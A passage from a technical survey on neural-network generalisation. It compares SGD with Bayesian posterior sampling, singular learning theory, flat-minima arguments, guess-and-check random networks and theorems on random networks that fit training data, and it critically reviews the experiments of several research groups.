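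| HMC | 89.64% | 94.01% | 70.91% |
| One SGD network | 83.44% | 85.48% | 71.04% |
| Average of 50 SGD networks | 88.49% | 91.52% | 76.99% |
| SGLD | 89.32% | 91.54% | 78.80% |

HMC's lead of six points over a single SGD network is misleading because HMC averages the predictions of many networks. The average of 50 SGD networks is a fairer comparison and comes within 1.2 points of HMC. Its predictions differ from HMC's on 8.5% of the test images, while the predictions of the HMC chains differ from one another on 6%. On this task, the posterior of a finite convolutional network is at least as good as SGD. This suggests that infinite-width predictors fall short mainly because they lose feature learning or something else specific to finite width, but the evidence is indirect because the infinite-width comparisons used different architectures.

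Guess and check produces a single network rather than an average, and single networks give a different result. Izmailov and colleagues report that individual HMC samples perform worse than SGD solutions because they have higher training loss, although averaging makes up for this on ordinary test images. Since the poorer fit alone could explain the gap, the result doesn't show how SGD compares with a posterior sample that fits the training data equally well.

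The prior also differs from the distribution of SGD's initial weights. HMC used a prior variance of 1/5 for every weight. A common initialisation rule sets the variance to 2 divided by the number of inputs to the neuron, which gives 0.0035 for 576 inputs. The difference may not matter much, because HMC's averaged predictions beat a single SGD network at every prior variance that Izmailov and colleagues tried.

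On corrupted images, HMC did much worse than the average of SGD networks and about as well as a single SGD network. Izmailov and colleagues reproduced this with a small fully connected network on MNIST. With strong noise added to the test images, SGD still classified nearly 60% correctly, compared with about 20% for a single HMC sample. At a temperature of 0.001, HMC did as well as SGD. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021), a follow-up paper, identified one reason. The corner pixels of MNIST images are always black, so the training data do not constrain the weights attached to them. In a posterior sample, these weights keep random values from the prior, so noise in the corners disturbs the output. SGD with weight decay shrinks the same weights towards zero. SGD and the posterior do differ here, but the difference concerns inputs unlike any in the training set.

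HMC may also have missed part of the posterior. For about 91% of the predicted probabilities, one chain gave nearly the same range of values as all three together, which is a good sign. But some weights differed clearly between chains, and no test can rule out a large region that none of them reached. Since HMC follows the gradient of the loss as SGD does, both could miss the same regions.

### Newer samplers

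Samplers now need much less computation. Sommer and Rügamer, who compiled results published in 2025 and 2026, report that sampling takes about as long as the initial training. On CIFAR-10, one sampler reached 91% accuracy with ResNet-18, a network of 11.2 million weights, compared with 90% for an average of separately trained networks. With a vision transformer of 22 million weights on another image dataset, both methods scored 77%, although the sampler's probabilities were better. Sampling made a fine-tuned Llama 3 language model better at recognising unfamiliar text but worse at predicting English.

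These studies were meant to improve predictions and uncertainty estimates, and they provide little evidence on whether SGD is necessary. The time estimate assumes that each chain already has a good starting point, which normally comes from ordinary training. Sommer and Rügamer add that a sampler's path stays local in such high-dimensional spaces. Samples collected near an SGD solution therefore can't show what a sampler would have found without SGD.

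### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed, describes the posterior near a minimum of the loss. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum. For small ε,

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ × (a power of ln(1/ε))

The exponent λ is called the learning coefficient. A small λ means the volume shrinks slowly as the limit on the loss becomes stricter.

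For the loss w², the weights with a loss below ε lie between −√ε and √ε. The volume is the length of this interval, 2√ε, so λ = 1/2. For w_1² + w_2², the volume is the area of a disc, πε, so λ = 1. In general, each direction in which the loss curves upwards quadratically adds 1/2 to λ, so a minimum that curves upwards in all N directions has λ = N/2.

The loss w_1²w_2² behaves differently. It is the squared error of a network that computes w_1w_2x when the input is 1 and the target is 0. The loss is zero along both axes, and at the point where they cross it has no curvature in any direction. Take weights between −1 and 1. In one quarter of this square, any w_2 is allowed while w_1 is below √ε, which contributes an area of √ε. Beyond that, w_2 can go up to √ε/w_1, which contributes √ε × ln(1/√ε). Over all four quarters,

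V(ε) = 4√ε [1 + ½ ln(1/ε)]

so λ is 1/2, with one extra logarithm. For ε = 0.0001, this region covers 5.6% of the square, while the disc for w_1² + w_2² covers 0.008%. Minima of this kind, where the curvature does not determine the volume, are called singular.

With n training examples, the posterior mass near a minimum is roughly proportional to n^−λ. If two regions fit equally well and have λ values of 10 and 12, then for n = 10,000 the first gets about 10^8 times the mass of the second, ignoring constants and logarithms. Watanabe also proved that if the model can represent the true function, the average excess test loss of the Bayesian prediction is about λ/n.

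The volume law also helps explain the sampling results. The training loss of a posterior sample averages about λT/n above the minimum. With λ = 5,000 and n = 50,000, this excess is 0.1 per example at T = 1 and 0.01 at T = 0.1. Individual HMC samples fit the training data worse than SGD solutions because far more of the weight space has a loss slightly above the minimum than at it. Lowering T moves the samples closer to the minimum.

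Joar Skalse, a co-author of some of the Oxford work on the prior, argued in a 2023 essay, *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, that the theory does not explain why neural networks generalise. It shows that a Bayesian learner prefers regions with a small λ, but not that the functions in those regions are the right ones for real data. Someone could design a model in which a complicated function has many redundant weights and a simple one has few. The complicated function would then have the smaller λ, and the posterior would favour it whenever both fit the data. The theorem about test loss would still hold for this model, because it describes what happens as n grows and the data eventually rule out every wrong function, but the finite training set of an overparameterised network leaves some wrong functions possible.

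This criticism is sound, and it resembles Pakman and colleagues' objection to using volume as an explanation. The theory precisely describes volume near a minimum, but it does not show that real architectures give small coefficients to simple functions.

Researchers estimate λ for a trained network by running SGLD close to its weights and measuring how far the loss rises. According to *From Global to Local* (2025), it is still an open theoretical problem whether such samplers converge at singular minima.

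### Flat minima and the rescaling objection

The idea that the shape of a minimum predicts generalisation is much older. In 1997, Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that networks generalise better at flat minima, which are surrounded by a large region of similarly low error, than at sharp ones. If the loss near a minimum is quadratic with curvatures h_1 to h_N, the region with excess loss below ε is an ellipsoid with radii √(2ε/h_i), so lower curvature means more volume.

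*Towards Understanding Generalization of Deep Learning* (Wu, Zhu and E, 2017) uses flatness to argue that the loss landscape, not SGD, explains generalisation. Wu, Zhu and E found bad minima by adding misleading examples to the training data, and reported that good minima had larger volumes, as measured by curvature. They also trained three networks on 10,000 MNIST images with and without random batches. The largest difference in average test accuracy was 1.5 percentage points (98.41% with random batches and 96.89% without), far smaller than the difference between good and bad minima.

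Their main claim is that the basins of attraction of good minima (the starting weights from which training reaches them) fill nearly all of weight space. If training from random weights nearly always ends at a good minimum, the good basins are larger by definition, so the claim only restates that observation. Separate measurements are needed to tell whether the low-loss regions themselves are larger.

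Laurent Dinh and co-authors raised a more basic objection to explaining generalisation by flatness in 2017. For example, a network that computes a × ReLU(bx), trained on the input 1 with the target 1, has squared error (ab − 1)² when b is positive. The weights a = b = 1 and a = 0.1, b = 10 both give zero error and produce the same output for every input. The largest curvature at a minimum is 2(a² + b²), which is 4 for the first pair and about 200 for the second. The same function can be at a flat or a sharp minimum, so flatness at one point cannot by itself determine how well a function generalises. The weights into and out of any layer of ReLU neurons can be rescaled in the same way.

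The objection doesn't affect the prior P(f), which already includes every rescaled version of the weights. Under a Gaussian prior with variance 1, the weight pair (0.1, 10) has a density about 10^21 times lower than (1, 1), so extreme rescalings contribute little. Flatness may still be informative when combined with the size of the weights. Wu and colleagues proved that, in ReLU networks with one hidden layer, the output's sensitivity to the input is bounded by the sum of a curvature term and a term for the size of the first-layer weights. Rescaling can lower one of these terms only by raising the other.

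### Estimating the volume around one network

Adam Scherlis and Nora Belrose, in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, measured the region in which a network behaves almost the same as a given trained one. They compared the two networks' output probabilities using the average Kullback-Leibler divergence, with a limit of 0.01. Their method picks a random direction u in weight space and searches for the distance r(u) at which the network first exceeds this limit. In N dimensions,

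volume = constant × average of r(u)^N

Weighting each point by the distribution used to initialise the network turns the volume into a probability. It also avoids the infinite volumes that occur when some weights have no effect on the output.

The estimate is correct on average, but nearly every individual estimate is far too low. Suppose the region is an ellipsoid with 1,000 axes, half with a radius of 1 and half with a radius of 100. Its volume is 10^1000 times that of a ball of radius 1. In almost every random direction, the short axes limit the distance to about 1.41, which gives an estimate of about 10^150 times the ball's volume. The rare directions that give much larger estimates, and so make the average correct, almost never appear in a sample. The chance of overestimating by a factor of k or more is at most 1/k, so the result is best read as a lower bound. Scherlis and Belrose raised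 this bound by sampling flatter directions more often and correcting for the uneven sampling. They identified the flatter directions from records that the Adam optimiser keeps.

For Pythia, a language model with 31 million weights, Scherlis and Belrose estimated the probability of drawing an equivalent network at random near the trained one as one in 10^360,000,000. This corresponds to a description length of about 1.2 billion bits, which is more than the roughly one billion bits needed to store 31 million weights at 32 bits each. Either the probability estimate is still far too low, or training has moved many weights far from where the starting distribution would place them. Scherlis and Belrose acknowledge that they don't know how close their estimates are to the truth.

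Comparisons between networks are more useful if the errors are similar. Scherlis and Belrose trained an image network with 3.4 million weights on CIFAR-10, once normally and once with a "poisoned" loss that rewarded mistakes on a separate set of images. The poisoned network fitted the training data but generalised worse, and it ended with a smaller local volume. Its volume was larger than the normal network's for much of training, but fell below it after about 30,000 steps, when the poisoned network's loss on ordinary test images also began to diverge from its loss on the poison set. In Pythia, the volume dropped quickly at the start of training and then declined steadily, as expected if the network's function becomes more complex as it learns.

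These results agree with the volume hypothesis but do not test it directly. For two regions A and B that both fit the training data, Scherlis and Belrose write

ln [P(training ends in A) / P(training ends in B)] = ln [volume of A / volume of B] + ln [density in A / density in B]

where the density is the probability of ending in a region per unit of its volume. The density term is the optimiser's own bias, and they did not measure it. They think it is probably smaller than the volume term, but consider it unlikely that training samples exactly from the posterior. The comparison with the poisoned network can't settle this, because a different loss produced that network.

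Local volume also leaves out every copy of the function elsewhere in weight space. For example, reordering the neurons in a layer of 1,024 gives about 10^2640 sets of weights with identical outputs. Pakman and colleagues instead ask how much of the entire region of weight space with no training error generalises well.

In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025), Fan and co-authors studied how the amount of training data affects the volumes of minima. When the training set was small, they found minima that generalised well but had small volumes, so training was unlikely to find them. With more data, the volumes of these minima became large relative to those of the alternatives. The relative volume of a good solution therefore depends partly on how many competing solutions the data have ruled out.

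## Drawing networks at random until one fits the data

Guess and check draws random weights until a network makes no training errors. It samples from the whole region of weight space that fits the data, not just the part near one trained network. Because the draws are independent, one function can only come up more often than another if it occupies more of that region.

### What the success rate measures

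If M draws produce N networks that fit the training set S, the success rate estimates the prior probability of fitting it:

P(S) ≈ N / M

When each weight is drawn uniformly between two limits, such as −1 and 1, the fraction of draws that fit the data estimates the fraction of the box of possible weights that fits. For example, 2,000 successes in 20 million draws would mean that about 0.01% of the box fits. The successful networks are also a fair sample of the fitting region, so their average test error shows how a typical fitting network performs. If SGD does better on average, the improvement comes from training.

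Finding one network that fits takes 1/P(S) draws on average, and this number soon becomes unmanageable as the training set grows. A function that labels images by coin flips fits n images from two classes with probability 1/2^n. That is one in 65,536 for 16 images, one in 4.3 billion for 32 and about one in 10^19 for 64. With ten classes the probability is 1/10^n, so 30 images would take an average of 10^30 draws.

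Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, use the coin-flip rate as a baseline. Random networks biased towards simple functions should fit the data more often than this when the labels follow a simple pattern. With very few images they can do worse, because many of them give every image the same label and so fail on any training set that contains both classes. Peleg and Hein usually used at most 32 images, but they also ran a check with 128 on the easy task of telling handwritten 0s from 7s. Fitting 128 images at the coin-flip rate would take more than 10^38 draws, so random networks must fit them far more often than chance.

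### How training examples filter random networks

A formula from 1990 predicts how the survivors of guess and check improve as the training set grows. In Schwartz, Samalam and colleagues (1990), *Exhaustive Learning*, the starting point is the density ρ_0(g) of random networks that label a fraction g of all inputs correctly. As in the PAC-Bayes argument, a network with accuracy g fits n random examples with probability g^n. Among the networks that fit all n examples, the density of those with accuracy g is therefore roughly

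ρ_n(g) = g^n ρ_0(g) / ∫ g^n ρ_0(g) dg

The formula is approximate because the integral is an average over training sets, and a particular set may be easier or harder to fit. Schwartz and colleagues computed an example numerically, using networks with binary weights on a small Boolean problem. In their theory, the whole curve of accuracy against training set size follows from ρ_0, which is fixed before any training data is used. Cohn and Tesauro contrast theories of this kind with the VC theorems, which give only an upper bound on the error, and this bound can be far above the typical error.

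Suppose that 1% of random networks have an accuracy of 95% and the other 99% have an accuracy of 60%. Among the networks that fit the data, each additional training example multiplies the ratio of more accurate to less accurate networks by 0.95/0.60, or about 1.58.

| Training examples | Share of good networks among those that fit | Average accuracy | Draws per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 60.4% | 1 |
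| 5 | 9% | 63.2% | 12 |
| 10 | 50% | 77.5% | 84 |
| 20 | 99% | 94.7% | 276 |

Now suppose the good networks are much rarer, at one in ten billion. They would then make up half of the networks that fit only after about 50 examples, and finding each network that fits would take about 63 billion draws. An experiment with 16 examples would find almost only mediocre networks. It would show that SGD is much better than random drawing at that size, but not whether this would still be true with more data. Guess and check is practical only with small training sets, which rule out the fewest networks.

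### The first comparison with SGD

Chiang and colleagues revived the procedure in 2023 to test whether SGD's bias is necessary. *Loss landscape is all you need*, the slides of a talk on their work, says they used LeNet, a small convolutional network from the 1990s, with more than 10,000 weights. Each task used two classes of images from MNIST or CIFAR-10, with between 2 and 32 training images. They drew the weights uniformly between −1 and 1. The network is large enough to classify all the training images correctly and all 10,000 test images wrongly, so very bad solutions exist.

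Guess and check rarely found such solutions. The networks it found generalised much better than linear models and, by Chiang and colleagues' measure, about as well as those trained with SGD. The researchers concluded that volume alone can make a network generalise when there are few training examples.

Chiang and colleagues grouped the networks by training loss and compared the accuracy of SGD with that of guess and check within each group. The loss is cross-entropy, which keeps falling after every label is correct if the network becomes more confident. Multiplying the weights by a large number can lower the loss in this way without changing any labels, so they first rescaled each layer's weights to a standard size. The normalised loss then reflects how clearly the network separates the two classes. Most of the networks from guess and check had a relatively high normalised loss, and according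 to the slides, SGD would do much better in a comparison without the groups.

Comparing networks at equal normalised loss is a serious limitation, because if SGD is biased towards networks with a low normalised loss, the comparison removes the effect it is meant to detect. It can still show whether SGD picks better networks than chance among those that separate the classes equally well. Chiang and colleagues also found that, among random networks that all fitted the training images perfectly, those with a lower normalised loss had better test accuracy. Much of SGD's success might therefore come from finding clearer separations between classes, and the architecture might be the reason those separations generalise.

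For larger training sets, Chiang and colleagues replaced guess and check with two other methods that use no gradients. Pattern search changes one weight at a time and keeps changes that reduce the loss. Greedy random search tries random points near the best solution so far and moves to a better one when it finds it. They used these methods on tasks with ten classes and 100 to 1,000 training examples, and again found test accuracy similar to SGD's.

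These results show that exact gradients are not essential, but they do not measure volume. Both searches move downhill in small steps, as gradient descent does, so where they end depends on the path and the shape of the loss surface. If a wide slope leads into a small region, far more searches could end there than its volume would suggest. Only guess and check finds each function in proportion to the weight space it occupies. Chiang and colleagues say that the larger experiments do not directly support the volume hypothesis.

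### SGD with better starting weights

Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison and traced the apparent tie to the starting weights. They used each method to produce 2,000 LeNets that correctly classified the same 16 images of 0s and 7s, then tested the networks on the 2,008 test images of those digits. SGD ran for 60 passes through the data with batches of two images.

| Method | Starting weights | Average test accuracy |
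|---|---|---|
| Guess and check | Uniform from −1 to 1 | 82.8% |
| SGD | Uniform from −1 to 1 | 83.6% |
| SGD | Standard (Kaiming) initialisation | 96.3% |

The first two rows reproduce the original tie, this time without grouping by loss. Weights between −1 and 1 are unusually large for SGD. They make the network's output scores so large that the loss is almost zero as soon as the predicted labels are right, so the gradients become tiny and training almost stops. Kaiming initialisation, the usual choice for ReLU networks, scales each layer's weights according to the layer's size. Guess and check does not benefit from this change, because rescaling a whole layer of a ReLU network multiplies the output scores by a positive number, which does not change the predicted labels.

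With the standard starting weights, SGD had an error rate of 3.7% and guess and check had one of 17.2%. Peleg and Hein found similar results for other digits and for pairs of classes from CIFAR-10. The architecture still accounts for much of the generalisation here, since a coin flip would get 50% right and a random LeNet that fits 16 images gets about 83%, but removing most of the remaining errors takes SGD.

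They also took 500 random networks that fitted the 16 images, found by guess and check, and trained them further with SGD. Average test accuracy rose from 82.5% to 95%, and nearly all the networks improved. This is the clearest evidence of an optimiser bias in these experiments. The networks began as samples from the posterior and made no training errors, so SGD had no mistakes to correct. It moved them to a small part of the fitting region where networks generalise unusually well.

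SGD's bias seems to involve more than a preference for low loss, since SGD does better even without long training. Peleg and Hein examined networks after a single pass through the data, which is eight steps with 16 images. The networks' normalised losses were about as high as those from guess and check, yet SGD was still more accurate at the same loss. This effect was smaller than the benefit of full training.

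These results need not contradict the rough agreement between SGD and the posterior that Mingard and colleagues found with 10,000 training images. The agreement was weaker with 1,000 images, and Peleg and Hein used only 16. They also kept training well after their networks first classified every training image correctly.

### Width and depth

Adding weights usually improves trained networks, which is the most surprising part of the overparameterisation puzzle. Chiang and colleagues reported that guess and check also improves with width, as expected if good solutions fill a larger share of the weight space in wider networks. Peleg and Hein dispute this because they disagree about how to compare the losses of networks of different sizes.

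Let s(x) be the network's score for the first class minus its score for the second, and let L be the fastest rate at which s can change as the image changes. An image x must then move a distance of at least

|s(x)| / L

before the network changes its label. This distance is a measure of the margin. Doubling the weights in one layer doubles both s and L, so the ratio stays the same. L is hard to calculate exactly, and Peleg and Hein estimated it from the steepest slope at any training or test image.

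Chiang and colleagues instead divided s by the product of the layers' norms, where a layer's norm is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. This product can change with width even when the network's function does not. For example, a layer that passes n signals through unchanged has n weights equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0, so its norm is √n. Widening it from 4 to 100 neurons raises its norm from 2 to 10 and makes the normalised score five times smaller, even though the layer still leaves its input unchanged.

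Among random networks in the same loss range, test accuracy rises with width under Chiang and colleagues' normalisation but falls under Peleg and Hein's. This makes the comparison an unsafe basis for a claim about volume. Peleg and Hein therefore rely mainly on average accuracy over all networks that fit the data, which needs no normalisation.

On this measure, increasing a network's width improves the accuracy of SGD but hardly affects that of guess and check. The LeNets used for MNIST ranged from 269 to 43,746 weights, and even the smallest could fit any labelling of the training sets. For each width and training set size, 100 networks were trained or drawn, and this was repeated with four sets of images. Guess and check improved slightly with width only among the narrowest LeNets on CIFAR-10. Width had similar effects on a fully connected network and a small ResNet.

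P(S) also stayed about the same, so the weights that fit the data took up a roughly constant share of the weight space. One would expect this if the networks are already close to the Gaussian-process limit, where extra neurons cannot change which functions are common. The benefit of width in these experiments must come from how SGD uses the additional weights, and SGD did reach larger margins in wider networks.

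When Peleg and Hein trained their narrowest network on 400 images, it still fitted every image and did well on the test set. So even this network has weights that generalise, but SGD does not find them from only a few images. Peleg and Hein ask whether a different optimiser could find them. If so, the advantage of large networks might partly be a side effect of using SGD.

Depth had the opposite effect. Peleg and Hein started with a LeNet of two convolutional and three fully connected layers and repeatedly removed the largest layer until one of each kind remained. Random networks that fitted the data generalised worse the deeper they were. With SGD, extra depth did not affect generalisation when the task was telling 0s from 7s, but made it worse on harder pairs such as 3s and 5s. Because the trend was mostly the same for both methods, Peleg and Hein attribute the harm to the architecture.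 They limit this claim to small training sets, since deep networks are known to do well when data are plentiful.

Deeper networks also had a lower P(S), which Peleg and Hein take to mean that these networks compute more complex functions. Another possible cause is the bias of deep ReLU networks towards constant functions, which can never fit a training set with eight 0s and eight 7s. In both explanations the architecture lowers P(S), but the second would mean that the deep networks are too simple rather than too complex.

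The effects of width and depth vary between models. In matrix factorisation, a simpler model than a full network, *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* proves that guess and check generalises worse as width increases and better as depth increases.

### Counting networks that are too rare to draw

With hundreds of training examples, the weight settings that fit are too rare to find by random drawing, but a method from statistical physics can estimate such small volumes. Fugao Wang and David Landau introduced it in 2001 to count the states of a physical system at each energy, including energies that almost never occur by chance. For a neural network, the method is used to estimate V(A, Q), the number of weight settings that classify A training examples and Q test examples correctly. If A is the size of the training set, the values of V for different Q give the distribution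 of test accuracy that guess and check would produce.

The Wang-Landau method takes a random walk through the weights and gradually learns to avoid places it has visited often. It starts by setting every V(A, Q) to 1 and then repeats these steps:

1. Change a few randomly chosen weights and find the new values of A and Q.
2. Accept the change with probability min(1, V(old) / V(new)), using the current estimates, and otherwise keep the old weights.
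3. Multiply V for the current pair (A, Q) by a factor f, which starts at about 2.718, and add one to the number of visits to that pair.
4. When all pairs have had nearly the same number of visits, reset the visit counts, replace f by its square root and continue.

The run ends when f is so close to 1 that the estimates barely change. By then the walk spends almost equal time on each pair, which happens only if V is proportional to the true counts.

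Suppose exactly one of a million weight settings fits the data. Independent draws find it once in a million attempts. With correct estimates, a walk that reaches this setting accepts a move away from it with probability 1 in 999,999, so in the long run it spends half its time there. The correction needed to equalise the visits measures how rare the setting is. The walk uses the test labels only to sort networks by accuracy, which does not affect how many networks have each accuracy.

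### Do typical networks beat SGD?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*, used a related method on ordinary networks with continuous weights. They treated each weight as a particle moving along a line, independently of the others, and estimated the entropy, which is the logarithm of the volume of weight space with a given training loss and test performance. The largest networks had about one million weights.

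At low training loss, the states with the highest entropy generally did better on test data than networks trained with SGD. Yang and colleagues call this the high-entropy advantage. It goes further than the volume hypothesis, because if typical networks only matched SGD, the optimiser's bias would already be unnecessary to explain generalisation. Pakman and colleagues say, slightly more cautiously, that typical networks in many of the models perform about as well as carefully optimised SGD or better.

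The high-entropy advantage was larger in narrower networks, and in one example it disappeared when the network was wide enough. This exception matters because the networks that pose the puzzle are usually very wide. It also fits Peleg and Hein's finding that extra width improves SGD but leaves typical networks about the same. If so, SGD should eventually catch up as width increases, and the advantage may be due as much to SGD training narrow networks poorly as to typical networks generalising well.

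A band of low training loss also differs slightly from the set of networks with no training errors. But this difference seems too small to explain why Yang and colleagues found typical networks at least as good as those trained by SGD, while Peleg and Hein found them much worse. Pakman and colleagues noticed that Yang and colleagues had used large training sets and Peleg and Hein had used tiny ones, and designed an experiment for the sizes in between.

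### From 30 to 600 training examples

Pakman and colleagues used small convolutional networks in which every weight is either −1 or +1. The base model has 75,958 weights, so there are 2^75,958 possible networks. A second model has an extra convolutional layer, and a third has a fully connected layer twice as wide. The researchers trained each model on all ten classes of MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, with 30, 300 or 600 images.

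To save time, they restricted the walk to networks with at most five training errors and with test accuracy in a ten-percentage-point range around the peak. They divided this range into overlapping parts, ran a separate walk in each and let neighbouring walks exchange networks. Each proposal flipped between three and nine weights, and about 40% of proposals succeeded. The longest run still took 645 hours, or nearly four weeks.

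Gradient descent cannot take small steps if a weight has only two possible values. Pakman and colleagues therefore used BinaryConnect, an algorithm that keeps a real number behind each weight. Training adjusts this number, and the network uses its sign as the weight. The table gives the base model's results with full-batch gradient descent, which uses all the training images at every step. The random networks' accuracy is the peak of the estimated distribution. The last column is the error rate of random networks divided by that of gradient descent.

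| Data | Training images | Accuracy, random networks | Accuracy, gradient descent | Gap in points | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 | 1.7 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 | 2.0 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 | 2.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 | 1.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 | 1.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 | 1.4 |

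Pakman and colleagues conclude that gradient descent's advantage generally shrinks as the training set grows. They think this resolves the conflict, since the optimiser's bias is essential when data are scarce and the architecture becomes more important as data accumulate.

The shrinking gap in percentage points is weak evidence, because two methods that both approach perfect accuracy must end up with a small gap, even if one always makes twice as many errors as the other. Gradient descent's advantage on MNIST grew when measured by the ratio of error rates. The ratio also rose for the deeper and wider models, from 1.6 to 1.9 and from 1.7 to 2.1.

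On Fashion-MNIST the ratio fell for all three models, which agrees better with Pakman and colleagues' conclusion. However, part of the fall came from gradient descent's results rather than from random networks catching up. Between 300 and 600 images, the base model's accuracy under gradient descent did not improve, and the deeper model's fell from 72.8% to 71.0%. These averages also vary by four or five points between runs.

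The choice of gradient method also matters. When Pakman and colleagues trained the base model on MNIST with 600 images, it reached only 81.7% accuracy with small batches, compared with 88.5% with full batches. Relative to this less accurate small-batch baseline, the ratio of error rates fell from 1.6 to 1.4. For the wider model, the ratio rose from 1.6 to 1.8 even with small batches.

In all six combinations of model and dataset, random networks that fitted 600 images did worse than networks trained by gradient descent on 300, whether the batches were full or small. At these sizes, switching from random sampling to gradient descent therefore improved performance more than doubling the training set did. Typical random networks never matched gradient descent in this experiment, whereas they beat it in Yang and colleagues' results.

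Pakman and colleagues also found that, for every model and dataset, the distribution of test accuracy among fitting networks became narrower with more data. We would expect this from the formula of Schwartz and colleagues, because the logarithm of g^n is n ln g, whose curvature at any given accuracy is proportional to n. With more examples, nearly all fitting networks therefore have about the same accuracy. This makes a typical network easier to describe, but its accuracy can still be well below what gradient descent achieves.

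Width had a different effect here than in Peleg and Hein's experiments. The wider model's typical accuracy was about one to two points higher than the base model's in five of the six comparisons and about equal in the sixth. Depth had mixed effects. Pakman and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the particular networks and data, and binary weights could be one of the relevant differences. Because the weights are binary, BinaryConnect has to stand in for ordinary SGD, whose behaviour depends on how far it can enlarge the margin by adjusting continuous weights.

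The trend might still continue until typical networks match gradient descent. Mingard and colleagues' Gaussian process is consistent with that, since it made slightly fewer errors than SGD after training on 10,000 MNIST images. But it describes infinitely wide networks on a two-class task, and 600 images are only 1% of the full MNIST training set. Nobody has yet measured how the ratio of error rates changes between these sizes for a single finite network.

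## Theorems on random networks that fit the data

Guess and check is impractical beyond a few dozen examples, but theorems can describe the networks it would find with any amount of data. The PAC-Bayes bound depends on P(S), which Valle Pérez and colleagues could only estimate. Since 2024, several theorems have given lower bounds on P(S) for finite networks by counting the weight settings that compute the target function.

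### How many examples a random network needs

In *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024) assume that a small teacher network produces the labels without error. The student is a larger network with random weights. The prior probability of the target, p, is the probability that the student computes exactly the same function as the teacher.

Guess and check is equivalent to testing, in order, a list of random networks drawn before seeing the training data. The teacher's function appears after about 1/p draws on average, and the search stops there if it hasn't already, because that function fits every example. The search therefore chooses from about 1/p functions. As in the PAC-Bayes argument, a function with an error of ε or more fits N random examples with a probability below e^(−εN). The chance that any function on the list has such an error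 and still fits is at most about e^(−εN)/p, which becomes small once N exceeds ln(1/p)/ε.

The length of the list varies from search to search, so the full theorem needs slightly more examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, a random network that fits the data has an error below ε if

N > [ln(1/p) + 3 ln(2/δ)] / ε

For a target with p = 10^−100, about 4,800 examples are enough for an error below 5% with 95% confidence. The PAC-Bayes bound requires a similar number, but only limits the average error of the networks that fit. The new theorem covers a single draw. Buzaglo and colleagues also derive a limit on the share of the fitting volume in which the error is ε or more. For nearly all training sets, this share is below

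2 exp(−[εN − ln(1/p)] / 6)

With p = 10^−100 and 10,000 examples, networks with an error of 5% or more make up less than 10^−19 of the fitting volume.

### Why spare neurons make the target more likely

The theorem is useful only if p is not too small. Suppose a student has M weights, each equally likely to take any of Q values. There are then Q^M possible settings. If only one of them computed the target, ln(1/p) would be M ln Q, and the theorem would require more examples than there are weights.

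However, most settings of a large network are redundant. Buzaglo and colleagues compare them to the random programs of the coding theorem, where short programs are likely only because bits after the end marker have no effect.

In a neural network, spare neurons play the part of the ignored bits. Take a student with one hidden layer, no threshold terms and an activation function that turns zero into zero. It computes the teacher's function if some of its hidden neurons copy the teacher's and all the others have an outgoing weight of zero. The incoming weights of those other neurons no longer matter. With d_0 inputs, d* hidden neurons in the teacher and d in the student, this gives

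p ≥ Q^−(d_0 d* + d)

Suppose there are 20 inputs, 5 teacher neurons, 1,000 student neurons and 4 possible values per weight. The student has 21,000 weights, but copying the teacher fixes only 1,100 of them, so ln(1/p) is at most 1,525. About 15,400 examples then guarantee an error below 10% with 95% confidence. If all 21,000 weights had to be fixed, the same calculation would require about 291,000 examples. The guarantee therefore covers a network with more weights than training examples, and it does not depend on SGD.

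Deeper networks need more care, because a spare neuron in one layer sends signals to the copied neurons in the next. In an ordinary fully connected network, all of those connections have to be zero. If the teacher has 10 neurons per layer and the student has 1,000, this fixes about 10,000 weights between two layers, out of a million. The cost falls to about 2,100 if each neuron also has a scale factor that multiplies its incoming signal, as in some forms of normalisation. Setting the scale and the threshold term to zero then switches off a spare neuron completely. For student widths d_l and teacher widths d*_l, the two results are

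ordinary network: ln(1/p) ≤ Σ (d*_l d_(l−1) + d*_l) ln Q

network with scale factors: ln(1/p) ≤ Σ (d*_l d*_(l−1) + 2d_l) ln Q

Both expressions grow with the width of the student, so the theorem only bounds how much the additional weights can harm generalisation. It does not explain why wider networks often generalise better.

The theorem also requires a small teacher to exist. No known network labels a real dataset such as ImageNet perfectly, so nobody knows how large its teacher would be. Buzaglo and colleagues calculated how small the teacher would have to be for their bound to match the measured error of existing networks. For ResNet-18, which gets about 30% of ImageNet wrong, the teacher would have to be a network with an eighth of the channels in each layer and about 241,000 weights. For the deeper ResNet-50, it would have to have about 159,000 weights. They point out that such a teacher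 could exist even if standard training could not find it. But assuming that it exists is a strong assumption, since ResNet-18 has more than 40 times as many weights and still makes many mistakes.

### Random networks that fit wrong labels

Real training sets contain wrong labels, which a small teacher would not reproduce. *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (Harel, Hoza and colleagues, 2024) extended the argument to training sets in which each of the teacher's labels is flipped with probability ε. The student still has to fit every label, including the wrong ones.

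To show that enough settings do this, Harel and colleagues constructed a network with two parts. One part copies the teacher, and the other outputs 1 on the mislabelled training examples. Two final layers reverse the teacher's answer whenever the second part outputs 1. The difficult step was making the second part small. They showed that it needs only about N × H(ε) weights, where H is the entropy formula used earlier for lopsided functions. This is close to the minimum number of bits needed to record which labels are wrong.

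The networks' weights are all 0 or 1, so each fixed weight halves the probability. P(S) is therefore at least about 2^(−N H(ε)), ignoring smaller terms. Putting this into the PAC-Bayes bound gives a test error of at most 1 − 2^(−H(ε)), the same limit that Harel and colleagues derived in a different way. With 10% of labels flipped, H(ε) is 0.469 and the limit is 27.7%.

If the flips do not depend on the input, they could prove a more exact result. The average error on new, equally noisy labels then approaches

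2ε(1 − ε)

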